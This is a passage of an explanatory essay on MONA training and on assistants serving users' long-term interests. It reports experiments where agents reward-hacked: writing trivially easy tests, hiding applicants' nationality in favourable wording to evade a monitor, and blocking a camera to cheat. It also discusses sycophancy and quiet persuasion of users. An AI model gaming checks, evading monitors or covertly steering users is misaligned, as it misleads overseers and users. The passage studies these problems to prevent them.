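In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. A second model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests and poor code that passed them. Its measured score was high, but its code did badly on better, unseen tests. The MONA version had a lower measured score but wrote better code. The team saw this over ten runs of each method.

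In the second, a model summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it based on the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. Farquhar and colleagues invented the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. The model earned 1 point for a correct decision and lost 1 for a wrong one, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The model with ordinary training beat that limit while rarely triggering the monitor. It had learned to describe the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. The MONA model got close to 0.4, and changing the nationality on an application didn't affect its decisions.

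The third was a small simulated world in which an agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the round when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera first can push in two. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released for this setting, along with a new experiment.

| Training | Cheats | Does the task as intended |
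|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with an ideal overseer | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with a learned overseer, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

The ideal overseer used exact calculations of how a well-behaved agent would fare after each step. Nobody will have those for real conversations, so Heath replaced them with two simple classifiers. One estimated the chance that a step belonged to good behaviour, the other estimated the chance that it belonged to cheating, and the approval was the difference between the two. The agent never cheated, but it usually failed at the task, and an agent that can't do the task has little chance to cheat. Heath also trained it for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most versions only once. His pilot is therefore weak evidence about whether a learned overseer is safe, though it suggests that a useful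 one takes some work to build.

Approval stops preventing multi-step cheating if it depends too much on outcomes. In another version of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model made a decision from each summary, and the result served as the summary's approval. The agent went back to hiding nationality in its choice of words, because this influenced the frozen copy. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues prefer an overseer's forecast to the simulated hindsight of Liang and colleagues. Simulated hindsight reduces flattery and false claims in single replies but may reward longer schemes.

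### What the overseer's forecast passes on

MONA has no effect on cheating that takes only one step, and Farquhar and colleagues give sycophancy as an example. A reply that flatters the user and immediately earns a high rating gets the same reward with or without MONA. Williams and colleagues' models learned to please simulated users at the users' expense even when they were trained to optimize only one or two messages ahead.

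A MONA agent can also gain by influencing the overseer before they rate the current step. But it has no incentive to influence later ratings, such as by gradually lowering the overseer's standards over a month. This is an advantage over hindsight ratings.

The overseer's forecast does not correct for present bias. The table compares an assistant that simply continues a chat at midnight with one that also persuades the user that being tired doesn't matter, so that they rate the next day at −3 instead of −8. Sending the user to bed scores 0. In both MONA rows, the overseer judges by the user's present standards and gives the rating before any persuasion has worked.

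| Training | Chat | Chat with persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, adding tonight's rating to tomorrow's | 6 − 8 = −2 | 6 − 3 = +3 |
| MONA, with the user as overseer (β = 0.7) | 6 − 5.6 = +0.4 | +0.4 |
| MONA, with an overseer who weighs both days equally | 6 − 8 = −2 | −2 |

Ordinary training corrects the user's present bias, because the next day's rating counts in full, but it also rewards persuasion. MONA removes that reward, but the bias remains if the user is the overseer. Only the last row avoids both problems, and it needs an overseer who isn't enjoying the chat, such as another person or the same user earlier in the day. Another person may have little idea how much the chat means to this user.

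These are calculations, since none of the experiments involved anything like present bias. Farquhar and colleagues also describe a compromise in which the agent looks a fixed number of steps ahead. If its horizon extended to the next day, the agent would take into account the user's real rating of how tired they were, but it would also be rewarded again for changing that rating. In the camera world, cheating became more common as the horizon grew.

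### What short-sightedness costs

Byrnes argued in 2023, before MONA had its name, that training of this kind would cripple very capable systems. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, he imagines an employee who believes, with every email, that the world will end just before they press Send and that their boss will then judge the email at the gates of heaven. This employee cares only about how the email looks to the boss, not about whether the project succeeds.

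Byrnes then describes an AI that is designing an aeroplane and proposes asking a supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel bolts. The proposal may be excellent, but the AI's boss hasn't been following the details. To reward the proposal properly, she must be able to distinguish it from perhaps a million similar-looking ones, and that might mean redoing much of the project. She has a similar problem if the AI asks to spend $225 on a laser safety standard to clear up a doubt, because she can't tell whether the doubt is real. Byrnes concludes that such an AI may be unable to do anything significant. He limits the argument to a particular kind of future AI and warns that it might not apply to language models.

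Farquhar and colleagues accept that a MONA agent may miss good strategies. In its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. A MONA agent would be unlikely to learn a move like that, because an overseer wouldn't have approved of it. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, whose cheating they think developers can usually detect and correct.

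But an overseer doesn't need to be able to do the task, because people can often recognise a good plan that they wouldn't have thought of. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that if the overseer's approval is an accurate estimate of how well an expert would do after each possible step, the agent does at least as well as the expert. If it is an accurate estimate of how well the best possible agent would do, the agent does as well as possible. The proofs don't address Byrnes's doubt that an overseer could supply such estimates in the middle of a long project. Some errors are easy to reverse, however. If an overseer approves the wrong click while an agent is booking a restaurant, the overseer can then approve the click that goes back.

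For conversation and everyday advice, the loss is probably small. Developers already often rate chatbots' replies one at a time, and a user can usually follow the reasoning behind comments on a letter. Agents that run long technical projects would lose more, but the published experiments don't show how much because they used tasks chosen to tempt an agent to cheat.

### Asking people what they would ideally want

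A system's designers can also ask people directly about their aims. Khambatta and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, built two recommendation systems. One predicted what each person would actually choose, and the other predicted what they would ideally like to choose. In an experiment with 6,488 people, those given the second system clicked somewhat less, but they felt better off, considered their time better spent, were willing to pay more for the service and were more likely to say they would use it again.

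This is encouraging for companies as well as users, because it suggests that serving people's ideals needn't drive them away. But these were people's own reports from an experiment, and feeling that they spent their time well can itself be near-term approval. Someone may feel virtuous for having looked at a worthy recommendation without getting much from it.

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli and colleagues (2025) showed Twitter users posts chosen by the site's engagement algorithm and posts from a chronological feed, and asked whether they wanted to see posts like each one. The algorithm favoured angry posts and posts hostile to the other political side, and users didn't prefer the political posts it chose. Re-ranking the posts by users' answers reduced the anger and hostility, but there was some sign that people would also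 see more from their own side.

The two studies use "what people say they want" in different senses. In one, people state an ideal before facing the temptation, so β reduces the pleasure and the later harm equally. In the other, people give a quick rating just after reading a post, although the question prompts more thought than a click does. Neither kind of answer corrects a false belief, and people who sincerely want posts that agree with them will get more such posts.

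Stated ideals can also err in the other direction, giving later benefits and costs too much weight, as if β were above 1. People like to think of themselves as readers of serious journalism, and may be embarrassed to tell a researcher or an app that they would ideally watch more cartoons. If someone states their aims as though β were 1.7, the evening with an old friend comes to 8 − (1.7 × 5) = −0.5 instead of +3, and a system that follows those aims will advise them to stay at home. Keinan and Kivetz's work on regret suggests that some people would later be sorry they stayed at home.

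Asking about trade-offs should help. People can easily say yes to "Do you want to read more long articles?", but to answer "How many of your seven free evenings should go on them?" they have to consider what they would give up. The system can also check back after a few weeks. If someone keeps skipping the documentaries they asked for, they may be giving in to temptation or may never have wanted them much, and the system should ask which it is.

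Stated aims leave people more clearly in charge than predicted reflection does, because people can read and change the system's description of what they want. Influence remains a risk if the system is rewarded for satisfying aims that it can also shape. A feed could persuade its users to aim lower, for example, because lower aims are easier to satisfy. A developer could reduce this incentive by judging each period's recommendations against the aims users stated before that period began.

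### Written principles and the charge of paternalism

The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 warns against serving people's short-term impulses at the expense of their long-term interests. It gives the example of a trusted friend, whom people return to because the friend is good for them, not out of compulsion. It says Claude may let people rely on it in ways they would endorse on reflection. For instance, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve.

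OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, tells the assistant not to flatter users. It also lets the assistant voice disagreement when someone proposes something against their own interests, as long as it respects their final decision. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on supporting users' ties to other people and discouraging emotional reliance on the assistant.

An obvious objection is that this is paternalism, because it steers people for their own good without their consent. A software company doesn't know what is good for millions of strangers. It may be wrong about the value of a late night, or treat an unusual way of life as a problem. Even when it is right, an adult may reasonably resent a lecture about sleep from a product they pay for. The company also has its own interests, and could describe almost any restriction as concern for its users.

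Defenders can reply that the principles restrict the means an assistant may use. Mentioning a drawback and then doing as the user asks leaves the choice with the user. Anthropic's constitution says that when a legal activity endangers only the person who wants help with it, Claude should generally lean towards respecting their autonomy. Defenders can also say that an assistant has to have some tone and habits, and that training on users' hearts also steers people towards whatever earns hearts.

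This is a good defence of open advice. It works less well for quiet steering, as when an assistant makes its replies a little duller after midnight so that the user will go to bed, because the user can't object to something they haven't noticed. Anthropic's constitution has a useful test for this, which is that something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing. An assistant could comfortably explain that it mentioned the time because it was late, but it would find it harder to admit that it had been dull on purpose.

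Principles can correct present bias if the person or model applying them in training isn't the one being tempted. For example, Anthropic has Claude use the constitution to rank possible replies, and Claude doesn't share a user's temptation to stay up late. The user's approval would no longer be enough to earn a high score, which removes one reason for the assistant to flatter them. However, the grading model may have very little information about the user, and the assistant might learn to produce replies that only seem caring.

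A principle affects behaviour only if training and testing enforce it. OpenAI's Model Spec told assistants not to be sycophantic in February 2025, two months before the company released the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, but its release tests didn't check for sycophancy. The study of disempowerment with Claude didn't include a similar model trained without such principles, so it doesn't show how much the principles helped.

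Users also need a way to correct the assistant's idea of their interests. Anthropic's constitution lets them switch off some protective habits, such as suggesting professional help when they only want to talk, provided there are no signs of danger. They should also be able to switch off remarks about bedtime, so that a nurse who works nights has to explain her hours only once.
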